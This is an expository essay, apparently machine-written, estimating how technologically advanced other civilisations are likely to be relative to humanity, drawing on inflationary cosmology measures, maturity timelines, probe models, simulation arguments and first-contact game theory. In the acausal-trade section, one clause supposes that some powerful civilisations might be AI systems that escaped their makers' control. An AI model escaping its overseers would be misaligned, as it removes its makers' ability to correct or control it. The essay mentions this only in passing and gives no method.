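Balbi (2017), in *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability*, tested what happens when the birth rate is not steady. Suppose a civilisation began transmitting t years ago, at a distance of D light years, and transmits for τ years. Its last signal has not yet passed us if

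t − τ ≤ D.

Balbi placed 10 million simulated civilisations at random within 1,000 light years of Earth and drew their lifetimes from an exponential distribution. In one version, their starting dates were spread evenly over the past 10 billion years. In the others, the dates followed a bell-shaped curve centred on one billion or four billion years ago. He ran each version 100 times and averaged the share of civilisations that met the condition.

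He then supposed that a million civilisations had existed within that distance, so that one in a million would have to meet the condition for us to expect one. Depending on the starting dates, the mean lifetime had to be anywhere from 1,000 to 100 million years, while the Drake equation gives about 10,000. The distributions he describes seem to imply a somewhat narrower range:

| When civilisations started | Detectable per million, if the mean lifetime is 10,000 years | Mean lifetime needed for one per million |
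|---|---|---|
| About 1 billion years ago, give or take 2 billion | 2.7 | 3,200 years |
| Evenly over 10 billion years | 1.1 | 9,300 years |
| About 4 billion years ago, give or take 2 billion | 0.3 | 35,000 years |
| About 4 billion years ago, give or take 1 billion | 0.0014 | 7 million years |

Almost all of the difference comes from how many civilisations started recently. In the last row, the present birth rate is about 750 times lower than in the even case, so most civilisations have to last a very long time for any to exist now.

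Balbi considers the first row closest to the estimates of planet ages. If that is right, assuming a steady birth rate changes the required lifetime by only about a factor of three, which is small compared with our uncertainty about lifetimes. The last row would be a serious problem, but it applies only if nearly all civilisations started within a few billion years of one another and long before us.

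Balbi also suggests searching other galaxies, because about a tenth of all civilisations within a billion light years would meet his condition even if they lasted only 1,000 years on average. That is a million times the share the Drake equation gives. But his condition includes signals still on their way, some of which will take most of a billion years to arrive. The share whose signals are reaching us now is 1,000 years out of 10 billion, or one in 10 million, the same as the Drake estimate.

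### The youngness paradox

A birth rate that grows extremely fast has a much stronger effect. Most cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a brief period of enormously fast expansion. Guth argues in *Eternal inflation and its implications* that in almost all versions of the theory, inflation never stops everywhere. Regions where it stops become "pocket universes", each with its own big bang, and ours would be one of them. The space between them keeps inflating and produces more pocket universes without end.

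The number of pocket universes is infinite, so the fraction with any given property is infinity divided by infinity. Guth illustrates the problem with whole numbers. In the usual order, half of them are odd. But if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, every number appears exactly once, and about two thirds of the numbers up to any late point are odd. To get a fraction, we need a rule for cutting the list off. Cosmologists call such a rule a measure, and choosing one is the measure problem.

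The obvious measure is to count everything up to some date and then let the date go to infinity. The date here is in proper time, the time that a clock carried along with the expanding space would show. Guth used this rule to ask whether the visible universe contains a civilisation more advanced than ours:

1. Inflating space grows by a factor of e about every 10⁻³⁷ seconds, and new pocket universes form in proportion to its volume.
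2. The number of pocket universes therefore grows by a factor of e to the power 10³⁷ every second. That is a number with about 4 × 10³⁶ digits.
3. Suppose a civilisation as advanced as ours needs at least some minimum time after its big bang to develop. Our universe must be at least that old.
4. For another civilisation in our universe to be one second more advanced, our universe must be at least one second older than the minimum.
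5. Universes that meet the condition in step 3 outnumber those that also meet the condition in step 4 by the factor in step 2.

It would therefore be almost impossible for any civilisation we could see to be even one second ahead of us. The evidence about planets and evolution makes no difference, because with five hard steps, finishing a second earlier after 4.6 billion years lowers the chance by about three parts in 10¹⁷, which is negligible compared with the factor in step 2.

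Guth remarks that this might explain why SETI has found nothing, but he thinks it more plausible that the measure is wrong, mainly because the same reasoning makes our own observations extremely unlikely. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, consider observers who evolved a billion years faster than we did. These observers would see a slightly hotter universe, with background radiation at 2.9 degrees above absolute zero instead of the 2.73 we measure. If inflation is as fast as De Simone and colleagues think likely, the measure favours those observers by a factor of about e to the power 10⁶⁰. Max Tegmark calculated that the chance of measuring less than 3 degrees would be one in 10 to the power 10⁵⁶. Guth, Kaiser and Nomura (2013), in *Inflationary Paradigm after Planck 2013*, conclude that observation has "emphatically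 ruled out" the proper-time measure.

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, show that this rule has an even worse problem, because it implies that typical observers would be random quantum fluctuations in the very early universe. Such observers appear at once, so they would outnumber those that have to evolve. Bousso and colleagues tried several modifications of the rule and found none that fitted the evidence.

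A possible objection to rejecting the measure in this way is Hartle and Srednicki's argument, cited by Ćirković and Balbi, that we can't reject a theory just because it implies that we are untypical. But every measure here describes the same physical universe, with the same civilisations in it. The measure is only a rule for assigning probabilities within that universe, and a rule that gives almost no probability to anything we observe is useless for that purpose.

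### What other measures give

*Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* has a toy model that shows how much depends on the cut-off. One pocket universe forms at the first step, two at the second, four at the third, and so on. All the universes last equally long and have the same constant population. Suppose each lasts ten steps. If we count everyone who lives before a given date, about half of them live in the first tenth of their universe's history and about one in 1,000 in the last tenth. If we instead count everyone who ever lives in the universes that form before that date, a tenth of them live in each tenth of their universe's history.

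Many cosmologists prefer to keep a cut-off date but measure time by how much space has expanded. On this "scale-factor" clock, every region doubles in size in the same amount of time, so fast-inflating regions get no extra weight. De Simone and colleagues calculate that the space available to observers like us is then about 0.8 times that available to observers who evolved a billion years faster. By the same formula, requiring a universe to be one second older lowers its weight by less than one part in 10¹⁷. So this measure gives us almost no evidence about whether another civilisation is ahead of us.

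Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, are less satisfied with the scale-factor clock. They describe a family of clocks in which a number β sets how strongly fast expansion counts, with β = 0 for the scale-factor clock. Any positive value brings back the youngness paradox, while any negative value produces the opposite problem, in which most observers would be "Boltzmann brains" in cold, empty space. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, describes these as brains that appear by chance out of the vacuum, complete with false memories. One could argue that β = 0 is special, or that no reasonable rule should be so sensitive to β.

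Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, tries to remove the Boltzmann brains in our universe by describing it as a static space in which masses grow. He finds that ordinary observers then far outnumber the brains. But he also regards this description as equivalent to the usual one, and equivalent descriptions must give the same number of brains.

Other measures avoid a universal date. Linde favours a "stationary" measure, which starts a separate clock for each kind of process once its growth is steady. Another approach counts only what lies within the region a single observer could interact with. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) notes that this approach avoids the youngness paradox but makes the answer depend heavily on how the multiverse began. Easther and Lim (2007), in *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, trace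 the paradox to the assumption that pocket universes form in a definite order. If the inflating space has no preferred clock, no such order exists and the paradox is an artefact of assuming one.

Cut-off dates can have strange effects even when the youngness bias is mild. In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin (2011) imagine two people who go to sleep after a fair coin toss determines which of them will wake after a minute and which after an hour. If the number of such experiments doubles every 59 minutes, short naps will have produced twice as many awakenings as long ones by any cut-off date. Each person, on waking, should therefore be two-thirds sure of having had the short nap.

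Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, take this to mean that time really stops at the cut-off, in which case some of the long sleepers never wake. They calculate that, under the most successful measures, our galaxy will probably reach the end of time within 5 billion years. Guth and Vanchurin reply that the cut-off is only a device for calculating a limit. Similarly, half of the whole numbers up to N exceed N when doubled, but that doesn't mean there is a largest number.

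Janssen still describes the measure problem as unsolved, but according to Guth and colleagues, all the measures that cosmologists currently consider acceptable avoid the youngness paradox. None of these measures gives us a reason to think we are the most advanced civilisation in the visible universe.

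## From greater age to technological maturity

We can infer from a civilisation's head start whether it is technologically mature only if we know how long it takes to reach maturity. Let M be the number of years needed to get from our present level to roughly all the capabilities that physics allows. If other civilisations develop at about our pace, those with a head start of more than M years are mature.

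The useful quantity is therefore the chance that the head start exceeds M, because the average head start can be very misleading. Suppose one civilisation in 1,000 is 5 billion years ahead of us and the rest are level with us. The average head start is 5 million years, but only 0.1% of civilisations could be mature. If instead every civilisation were 20,000 years ahead and M were 10,000 years, the average would be far smaller, but all of them would be mature.

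### One threshold, three assumptions

If M is 10,000 years and our age is 100 years, counted from our first use of radio, a mature civilisation must be more than 10,100 years old. The table gives the chance that a civilisation is that old under three assumptions from earlier sections.

| Assumption about existing civilisations | Average head start | Chance that another one is mature |
|---|---|---|
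| We and they are both random picks, and we know nothing else about lifetimes | Infinite | 1% |
| 99% of those that start last 1,000 years, and 1% last 10 million | 4.95 million years | 99% |
| They have started at a steady rate for a billion years, and none has ended | 500 million years | 99.999% |

The 1% comes from the symmetry rule, under which the chance that another civilisation is more than k times our age is 1/(1+k). The threshold is 101 times our age, so the chance is 1 in 102. In the galaxy where 99% die young, about 100 of the 101 existing civilisations are long-lived, and each passes the threshold after the first 0.1% of its life. If no civilisation ever ends, only those that started in the last 10,100 years are immature, or about one in 99,000.

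The symmetry rule gives the largest average lead and the smallest chance of maturity. That average is infinite only because the rule assigns a tiny probability to enormous ages.

The answers differ mainly because they use our own age differently. Under the symmetry rule, our age of 100 years is our only information about how long civilisations last, so a civilisation a hundred times older would be unusual. In the other two rows we chose the lifetimes, and our age only helps to set the threshold. If we treated humanity as a random pick there too, as Whitmire does, our youth would be evidence against both populations, because the chance of being this young would be 1 in 1,000 in the first and 1 in 10 million in the second.

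The other crux is whether some civilisations survive past the threshold, and a small fraction would be enough. If one in 10,000 lasted 10 million years and the others lasted 1,000, half of the civilisations existing at any time would be mature. If none lasted 10,000 years, none would be mature.

We don't know M either, so we should average the chance of maturity over the possible values of M instead of using the average M. Suppose M is equally likely to be 100 years or a million. The symmetry rule gives a 33% chance of maturity in the first case and 0.01% in the second, which average to about 17%. Using the average M of about 500,000 years would give 0.02%.

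### How long maturity takes

Nobody has watched a civilisation reach maturity, so every estimate of M is an extrapolation. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) argues that M is at least finite for a civilisation that keeps trying. Its technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, a civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring.

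The conjecture could be false if some physically possible technologies are too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or if a civilisation continues its research but still never develops some possible technologies. It also doesn't specify when they would be developed. Bostrom asks people who doubt a technology whether they think it is impossible or just far off, and suggests they consider timescales of 50, 200 and 10,000 years. He also mentions the view that many of the possible revolutionary technologies will arrive within several hundred years.

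Energy use gives a more definite figure. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. In a later version of his scale, each whole step multiplies power by 10 billion, and humanity is at about 0.72. If our energy use grew by 1% a year, we would take about 3,000 years to reach level 2, the power output of a star. Kardashev made a similar calculation in 1964 and got 3,200 years.

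But energy use is a doubtful measure of maturity. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), all ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now stay below the limit set by the available starlight. A follow-up with the same main title, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), argues that thermodynamics may make that limit unreachable. Bostrom defines maturity by what a civilisation can do, so one that could capture its star's light but saw no reason to would still count as mature.

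Artificial intelligence could make M much shorter. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom points out that this feedback leads to an explosion only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, because the easiest improvements come first.

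*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast technology might advance with AI. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The efficiency of AI models was improving about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold. If those trends continued until AI did as much research as people, its research effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year. Forethought concludes that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

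Forethought expects the speed-up to be greatest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and AI systems have since proved major open conjectures. It expects a much smaller speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics. If M would be 10,000 years without AI, and AI makes nine tenths of the work ten times as fast, M falls to 1,900 years. The remaining tenth would keep M at 1,000 years or more however fast the AI became, unless AI also found ways around the slow experiments.

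A shorter M changes the estimate most under the symmetry rule. If M is 100 years, the rule's chance that another civilisation is mature rises from 1% to 33%. As M approaches zero, the chance approaches one half, because half of the other civilisations are older than us. The other two rows of the table barely change. A very short M also makes age a worse guide to maturity, since a civilisation slightly younger than ours could be mature if it took a few decades less than us to get from its first radio to advanced AI.

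AI might also replace the civilisation that built it. Kipping and colleagues count any intelligence, including artificial intelligence, as a civilisation if it produces detectable technology. By their definition, a civilisation would continue to age if its machines outlived its biological members.

Bostrom describes a possible link between survival and maturity. Creating superintelligence might be extremely dangerous, but a civilisation that survived it could be far more likely to keep surviving, because it would have superintelligent planning and might have spread to several planets. In that case, most civilisations would die around the time of the transition and a few would last for a very long time, much as in the galaxy where 99% die young. The survivors would have reached maturity, or come close to it, in the same period that made them safe, so almost any very old civilisation would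 be mature.

### A ceiling on technology

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes that technology stops improving at a level not very far above ours. In his view, other civilisations may be much more advanced than we are, but none has made a leap comparable to harnessing electricity or found a use for laws of physics unknown to us. He calls this "mundanity" and offers it to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. If civilisations usually last much longer than we have had advanced technology, nearly all of them have reached this plateau. We would therefore expect to be behind, but a civilisation a million years ahead of us would be no more capable than one a few thousand years ahead.

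Whether such a civilisation is mature depends on why it stopped advancing. If civilisations stop because they have reached the limits of physics, all those that have stopped are mature, though maturity would be less impressive than people imagine and M would probably be short. If they stop well below those limits, a billion-year lead is no evidence of maturity.

Corbet argues mainly for a limit set by physics, and his evidence is thin. He notes that computer chips are improving more slowly, that one analysis found papers and patents becoming less disruptive, and that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. He accepts that the slowdown might be temporary, but says a fundamental limit must come eventually. That is true, but it doesn't show that the limit is near our own level. Energy use per person can also fall because a country uses energy more efficiently.

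He makes a better point about fundamental physics. Understanding electromagnetism transformed technology, but it is hard to see what anyone would build from knowing what dark matter is. He also thinks runaway progress in AI, if it happened, would affect the virtual world far more than the physical one. His remark that AI seemed far from human-level general intelligence is less convincing now than when he made it.

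Bostrom considers three reasons why humanity might level off permanently, and finds all of them unlikely:

- *Physics forbids going further.* The known laws seem to allow much more advanced technology than ours, including ways of radically changing what human life is like.
- *It is too difficult.* A long series of feasible steps only causes delay. To stop progress for good, some barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.
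- *People choose to stop.* Every country would have to stop and never change its mind, and enforcing that might itself require technology that transformed society.

He adds that a plateau becomes less likely the longer it has to last, because even a small chance of leaving it adds up. This holds only if the chance doesn't shrink too fast. If a civilisation has a 10% chance of resuming development in the first century of a plateau, and the chance halves every century after that, it has about an 81% chance of never leaving. Bostrom allows for something like this when he says that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance could keep a civilisation on a plateau.

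Corbet also has to explain why nobody on the plateau has filled the galaxy with self-replicating probes. He suggests that a civilisation might fear its probes becoming dangerous, and that after meeting enough others with the same technology, it would see little reason to look for more. In his toy model there are 100,000 civilisations in the galaxy, the probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light, and a civilisation loses interest after 100 encounters. Exploration stops after about 1.85 million years, when the probes have covered around 0.1% of the galaxy.

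He admits that this may be the weakest part of the argument, because it requires either that every explorer loses interest after finding enough neighbours or that nobody in the galaxy wants to send such probes. But he says that finding a beacon, a Dyson sphere or an alien object in the solar system would disprove the hypothesis.

### Collapse and recovery

M is the time needed if development continues without interruption, but civilisations may suffer setbacks. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated such setbacks across ten possible futures of the Earth, each lasting 1,000 years.

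1. In each active year, technology improves by a fixed amount and resources fall by a fixed amount.
2. The civilisation collapses if its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It keeps only a fraction of its technology.
3. It does nothing during a recovery period, which lasts between 20 and 100 years in the futures where collapse is possible. Then it starts again with part of its original resources.

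They ran each future 200 times. Two futures never collapsed, one avoided collapse in about two thirds of its runs, and the other seven collapsed every time. Civilisation was active for 38% to 100% of the thousand years, depending on the future.

Inactivity alone makes little difference to maturity. A civilisation that is active 38% of the time would need about 26,000 years to fit in 10,000 years of development, which is still short compared with leads of millions of years. Losing technology at each collapse matters much more. Suppose technology grows by g between collapses and a fraction c survives each one. If T is the level just before a collapse, the level just before the next one is cT + g. After many cycles it settles at

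T = g / (1 − c).

In the "Living with the Land" future, the resources that remain after a collapse last 24 years. Technology grows by 0.144 in that time, where today's level is 1, and a fifth of all technology survives the next collapse. The long-run level is therefore 0.144/0.8, or 0.18. With the paper's figures, all seven futures that always collapse would settle between 0.17 and 0.81, below today's level, if the cycles continued. A civilisation that went through such cycles for a million years would be far older than us but less advanced.

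Blanco and colleagues say they assumed values for collapse and recovery to fit each story, rather than measuring them. In their model, civilisations never go extinct or learn from their collapses. Bostrom doubts that such cycles could last, because their cause would have to be strong enough to undo every recovery but never strong enough to kill everyone. In the story "Living with the Land", a civilisation would go through about 8,000 cycles in a million years. If each cycle had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in extinction or lasting recovery, the chance that the civilisation would still be cycling after a million years would be about one in 3,000.

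Blanco and colleagues suggest that intermittent activity could explain why we haven't detected anyone. But in their simulations, it reduces the number of civilisations active at a given time by less than a factor of three, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about how many there are.

### Lasting without expanding

Some people argue that long-lasting civilisations don't expand. Sagan and William Newman wrote in 1983 that aggressive, territorial societies do not survive long after they invent weapons that can destroy them. The civilisations that live long enough to settle much of the galaxy would then be the least likely to conquer it.

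Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) reach a similar conclusion in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* by considering limits on resources. Consumption can't grow exponentially forever on a finite planet, so a fast-growing civilisation eventually slows down or collapses. They note that human societies have done both, and suggest that the same might happen across a solar system or a galaxy. We would then see no galactic empires, although slow-growing civilisations might be common.

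This breaks the link between age and size but not the link between age and capability. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that slow-growing societies are just as intelligent as fast-growing ones and might be able to settle other stars. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) extends the argument to economics: a civilisation that lasts would probably keep its economy at a steady size or shrink it. That might slow its research, but if M is thousands of years and the civilisation has existed for millions, it could still be mature.

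Growth would have to be extremely slow, though. A civilisation that increased the number of star systems it occupied by only 0.0001% a year would go from one to 100 billion in about 25 million years. To leave most of the galaxy empty after 5 billion years, it would have to grow by less than about five parts in a billion per year, so in practice it would have to stop expanding. The argument that exponential growth can't last forever doesn't explain why every civilisation would stop so early, with nearly all the galaxy's resources unused.

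A more worrying possibility is that advanced technology itself kills civilisations, which would weaken the link between age and maturity. Suppose half of all civilisations deliberately stop developing and survive, while the other half carry on and nine tenths of them soon die. If all the survivors then last equally long, 10 out of every 11 old civilisations will be ones that stopped. Most civilisations existing at any given moment would still be long-lived, but most of those would never reach maturity. Nobody has evidence about either proportion. In the opposite scenario, superintelligence makes its survivors safe, and we can't tell from a civilisation's age which scenario is right.

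### Older and harder to detect

The table covers civilisations that exist, and the ones we detect might be different. Kipping and colleagues mention the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder's suggestion that a sufficiently advanced civilisation would be indistinguishable from nature. They also expect that we won't find very old civilisations by their pollution, since no civilisation could keep polluting its planet for that long.

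Suppose a mature civilisation is 100 times harder to detect than an immature one. In the galaxy where 99% die young, there are about 100 mature civilisations and one immature one at any time, so the chance that a civilisation we detect is mature falls from 99% to about 48%. If no civilisation ever ends, the chance falls only from 99.999% to 99.9%.

If we first encountered another civilisation through a probe, the selection would probably work the other way. Centauri Dreams' *The Order of Interstellar Arrival* (2023) describes a model by the astronomer Graeme Smith in which a civilisation keeps launching faster probes that overtake its earlier ones. The first probe to reach us would probably be one of the later, more advanced ones, and the farther it had travelled, the bigger the gap between its technology and ours would tend to be.

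## Observers picked out by what they can do

A civilisation whose probe reached the solar system would be able to send probes between stars, so we would know something about its technology before assuming anything about random selection. People define many hypothetical observers by an ability, such as reaching us, watching us unseen, simulating us, or predicting our behaviour from far away. How advanced these observers are depends mostly on how hard the ability is to acquire.

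Suppose half of all mature civilisations can simulate whole societies in detail, but only one in a million immature ones can. By Bayes' theorem, learning that a civilisation has this ability multiplies the odds that it is mature by 500,000.

| Share of existing civilisations that are mature | Chance that one with the ability is mature | Expected number with the ability, per 100 civilisations |
|---|---|---|
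| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 99.98% | 0.5 |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 50 |

Our sampling assumptions affect the first column but hardly change the second. They change the third by a factor of nearly 10,000, so they matter a great deal for whether such observers exist.

This works only for difficult abilities. If mature and immature civilisations were equally likely to send radio signals, learning that a civilisation sends them would tell us nothing about its maturity. An ability is also evidence only that a civilisation has the technology it requires, and a civilisation may have that technology while still far from mature.

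### Probes

Sending something to another star is not very demanding. We are nowhere near mature, yet our Voyager probes are leaving the solar system. But, as noted earlier, the first probe to arrive would probably be one of the later ones sent. Smith (2022) shows how to calculate which one in *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations*.

1. The first probe would take T years to reach its destination.
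2. Each later generation, d years apart, adds the first probe's speed again. A probe launched after t years therefore takes T/(1 + t/d) years.
3. It arrives t + T/(1 + t/d) years after the programme began. This is smallest when t = √(Td) − d.
4. The first probe to arrive therefore belongs to generation √(T/d) − 1, counting the original as generation zero.

Smith uses Voyager 2's speed for the first probe and, very tentatively, 100 years for d. He also considers exponential progress, in which speed grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 200 years. His formulas give these results:

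| Distance | Progress | Launch of the first probe to arrive | Its arrival | Its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light years | Steady | Year 2,730 | Year 5,560 | 420 km/s |
| 100 light years | Steady | Year 14,000 | Year 28,200 | 2,100 km/s |
| 4 light years | Exponential | Year 1,200 | Year 1,400 | 6,000 km/s |
| 100 light years | Exponential | Year 1,840 | Year 2,040 | 150,000 km/s |

If a civilisation takes 10,000 years to mature from our stage, only the second row implies that the senders were mature at launch. But after less than 2,000 years of progress, the senders in the last row launched a probe that travels at half the speed of light, so they might have needed much less than 10,000 years to mature.

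Smith admits that he builds in part of the technology gap by assuming that the receiving civilisation can't send interstellar probes itself. His model also assumes that the senders survive and keep launching probes. If a civilisation four light years away stopped launching after 500 years, its fastest probe would be only six times as fast as Voyager 2 and would arrive about 13,800 years after the programme began, by which time its makers might have been dead for 13,000 years.

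*Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) suggests that an autonomous probe could learn our languages from our broadcasts and talk to us with almost no delay, without revealing where it came from, even after its makers had died out.

Smith's model describes the first probe, assuming somebody sends one. He wonders whether unidentified aerial phenomena could be such probes, but the model doesn't estimate the probability that any senders exist. For that we need to know how many civilisations there are and how long they last. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) calculates the age at which a radio civilisation becomes likely to receive a probe or a deliberate signal, and finds that this age depends on the number of civilisations in the galaxy. It estimates that two-way communication requires civilisations to last more than about 3,000 years.

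### Hidden watchers

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane makes the usual case that a typical civilisation would be far ahead of us, based on the ages of planets and how young our own civilisation is. He then restricts "civilisation" to advanced ones and credits them with the ability to hide themselves and their planets. With this definition, his argument no longer depends on the ages of planets.

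Lane expects such a civilisation to want information more than materials, because information is far easier to send home. It would therefore have a reason to watch us and, if it feared other civilisations, a reason to stay hidden.

If we looked for a watcher and found none, we should become less confident that there is one but more confident that any watcher is highly capable. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that somebody is watching the Earth, and one watcher in ten could hide from any search we can make. If a search that would have found all the others finds nothing, the chance of a watcher falls to

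(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%.

Any remaining watcher must be one of those that can hide from us.

### Simulators

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage of very advanced technology, posthuman civilisations almost never simulate people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) presumes that the simulators would be technologically mature and superintelligent, with "eons" to perfect their methods. He presumes this because he thinks the task requires it, not because he infers it from a sample of civilisations.

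The random draw in this argument is us. We treat ourselves as a random pick from everyone with experiences like ours, simulated or not, which is a much narrower reference class than all observers. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations mature and run N simulations each, and every history, real or simulated, contains equally many people like us. There are then fN simulated histories for each real one, and the simulated share of such people is

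fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in 1,000 runs a million simulations, 99.9% of these people are simulated. If only one in a billion runs that many, 0.1% are. The simulators are equally advanced in both cases. Bostrom notes that if we found hazards that destroyed practically every advanced civilisation, we should think it less likely that we are simulated, because the hazards would be evidence that simulators are rare, though not that they are less capable.

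The share of people who are simulated depends heavily on the assumption that every history has equally many people. Suppose the 999 civilisations that never mature stay on a technological plateau for so long that each has a million times as many people as the one that matures. Only 0.1% of all people would then be simulated, even though there are still 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) offer two repairs in *A patch for the simulation argument*. One is to assume that the time civilisations spend before the posthuman stage doesn't differ by a vast factor. The other is to use what we know about our place in history. We live early, while most people on a long plateau live late, so we should compare ourselves only with other early people, which returns the simulated share to 99.9%.

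A simulator might have no meaningful head start on us, because the date in our world need not correspond to any date in theirs. Bostrom also sketches a "terraformation argument", in which an advanced civilisation prepared our planet and seeded it with life. Dates matter in this argument, because the seeding must have happened roughly four billion years ago, and few civilisations may have arisen by then. If the civilisation that seeded the Earth still exists, it is about four billion years ahead of us, whatever the typical civilisation is like.

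### Partners who never communicate

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can't communicate with or affect each other. Each works out what the other would do, and acts expecting the other to reason the same way. Whether this is rational depends on one's theory of decision-making. In the usual scenario, an advanced civilisation simulates a distant one that may be simulating it in return, and each makes something the other values. Anyone who can simulate a civilisation has very advanced technology by definition.

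But the agents may not need simulations. They could construct proofs about each other's reasoning, which would take far less computation than nested simulations. Or they could ask which norms most civilisations would accept, as human moral philosophers arguably do already. If that is enough, civilisations like ours can take part, and we again need sampling assumptions to estimate how advanced a typical partner is. We would also have to weight each partner by what it can offer. A few civilisations with vast resources could count for more than all the others combined, and some of them might be AI systems that had escaped their makers' control.

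There may be too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all, so each could simulate only a sample. If there are a trillion and each simulates a million, the chance that a civilisation you simulate also simulates you is one in a million. You might then do better to accept what others give to civilisations in general and give nothing back. If enough civilisations did this, the trade would collapse.

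A possible reply is that, on average, a million others would still simulate you, and they could choose to reward you only if you treated the civilisations in your own sample well. This requires the others to enforce the rule and to run simulations accurate enough to show how you treat those civilisations. The disagreement is about whether such trade happens at all, and settling it would not change how advanced a civilisation must be to run the simulations.

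### Whether to advertise ourselves

The chance that another civilisation is stronger than us matters most when we are deciding whether to send messages into space. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) argues that if life is common, a typical species should expect others to be more advanced and more likely to win any struggle. This is reasonable even if we are a random pick from existing civilisations, because with k others, the chance that we are the oldest is only 1/(k+1). With nine others, the chance that at least one is older is 90%.

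Kent points out that a message nobody receives is wasted, so we should assume that somebody receives it and ask how likely they are to harm us. Since the harm would probably be extinction, he thinks even a small probability of it could outweigh the benefits of sending the message.

Suppose a message reaches one civilisation. Friendly contact is worth 1 unit, and the destruction of humanity costs 1,000. Only a civilisation with about 3,000 years of radio behind it, roughly what Smith's slower model requires for the nearest star, can reach us. One in 100 of those would destroy us, and all other contact is friendly. If p is the chance that the listener is that old, the expected value of sending the message is

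(1 − 0.01p) × 1 − 0.01p × 1,000 = 1 − 10.01p.

We should send the message if p is less than about 10%. If we and the listener are both random picks from the existing civilisations, and we know nothing else about lifetimes, p is about 3% and the expected value is +0.7. In the galaxy where 99% of civilisations die young, p is 99% and the expected value is −8.9. If lifetimes are exponentially distributed, the assumptions that gave 3% for one listener give a 16% chance that at least one of 100 listeners is old enough. The expected value is then negative unless the benefits also grow with the number of listeners.

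The calculation assumes that we would benefit as much from contact with weaker civilisations as with stronger ones. If we could learn only from those advanced enough to reach us, the expected value would be p × (0.99 − 10), which is negative for every p. With these payoffs, we should then send the message only if the probability that a stronger civilisation attacks is below about one in 1,000, whatever the value of p.

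Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* reports a 2023 study by Steven Firth that gives reasons to expect a low probability. The study concerns the Hobbesian trap, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each attacks for fear that the other will. Firth argues that civilisations are more likely to pursue the rewards of cooperation than to avoid every risk. They must have cooperated among themselves to develop technology, and any that could reach us would probably have overcome serious social and environmental problems.

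Firth infers a civilisation's character from its abilities, which is much less reliable than inferring its technology. Humans cooperated to build both space probes and nuclear weapons. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* adds that we probably can't predict what extraterrestrials would find rational without knowing their appetite for risk. Kent also rejects the idea that an advanced civilisation would find us not worth conquering, because a few bored individuals might do it for fun if it took little enough effort.

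In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulate the trap with two civilisations. The stronger can destroy the weaker, but the weaker may later overtake it. Destruction carries a penalty of 1, and attacking carries a moral penalty that they vary.

- If attacking costs nothing, the stronger civilisation always attacks.
- If it costs 0.1, and each civilisation knows this and reasons about the other's beliefs, the stronger never attacks.
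- If it costs 0.1 but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has no scruples, the stronger attacks up to about 23% of the time. The weaker hides about 30% to 50% of the time.

The 23% figure has a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points, so the model is better evidence that doubt can provoke attacks than of how often it would do so. Kuusela and Roy also assume that attacks arrive instantly and destroy the target completely. In reality, the target might have grown stronger by the time the attack arrived.

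In this model, a civilisation with scruples attacks only because it fears the other will overtake it. Nobody could overtake a technologically mature civilisation in technology, although a rival might still outgrow it. Maturity would therefore make a civilisation more able to destroy us but give it less reason to. Lane disagrees, arguing that no civilisation could be certain it had discovered all of physics. He adds that a very long-lived civilisation might take a threat a million years away as seriously as we take one a century away.

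An attacker might also have to worry about third parties. Kent notes that a conspicuous planet going quiet could alert others to the attacker's presence. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest there are many we haven't seen, and that this could prevent a Hobbesian trap. If they are right, more civilisations would make it more likely that one could destroy us, but might also make that civilisation less willing to try.
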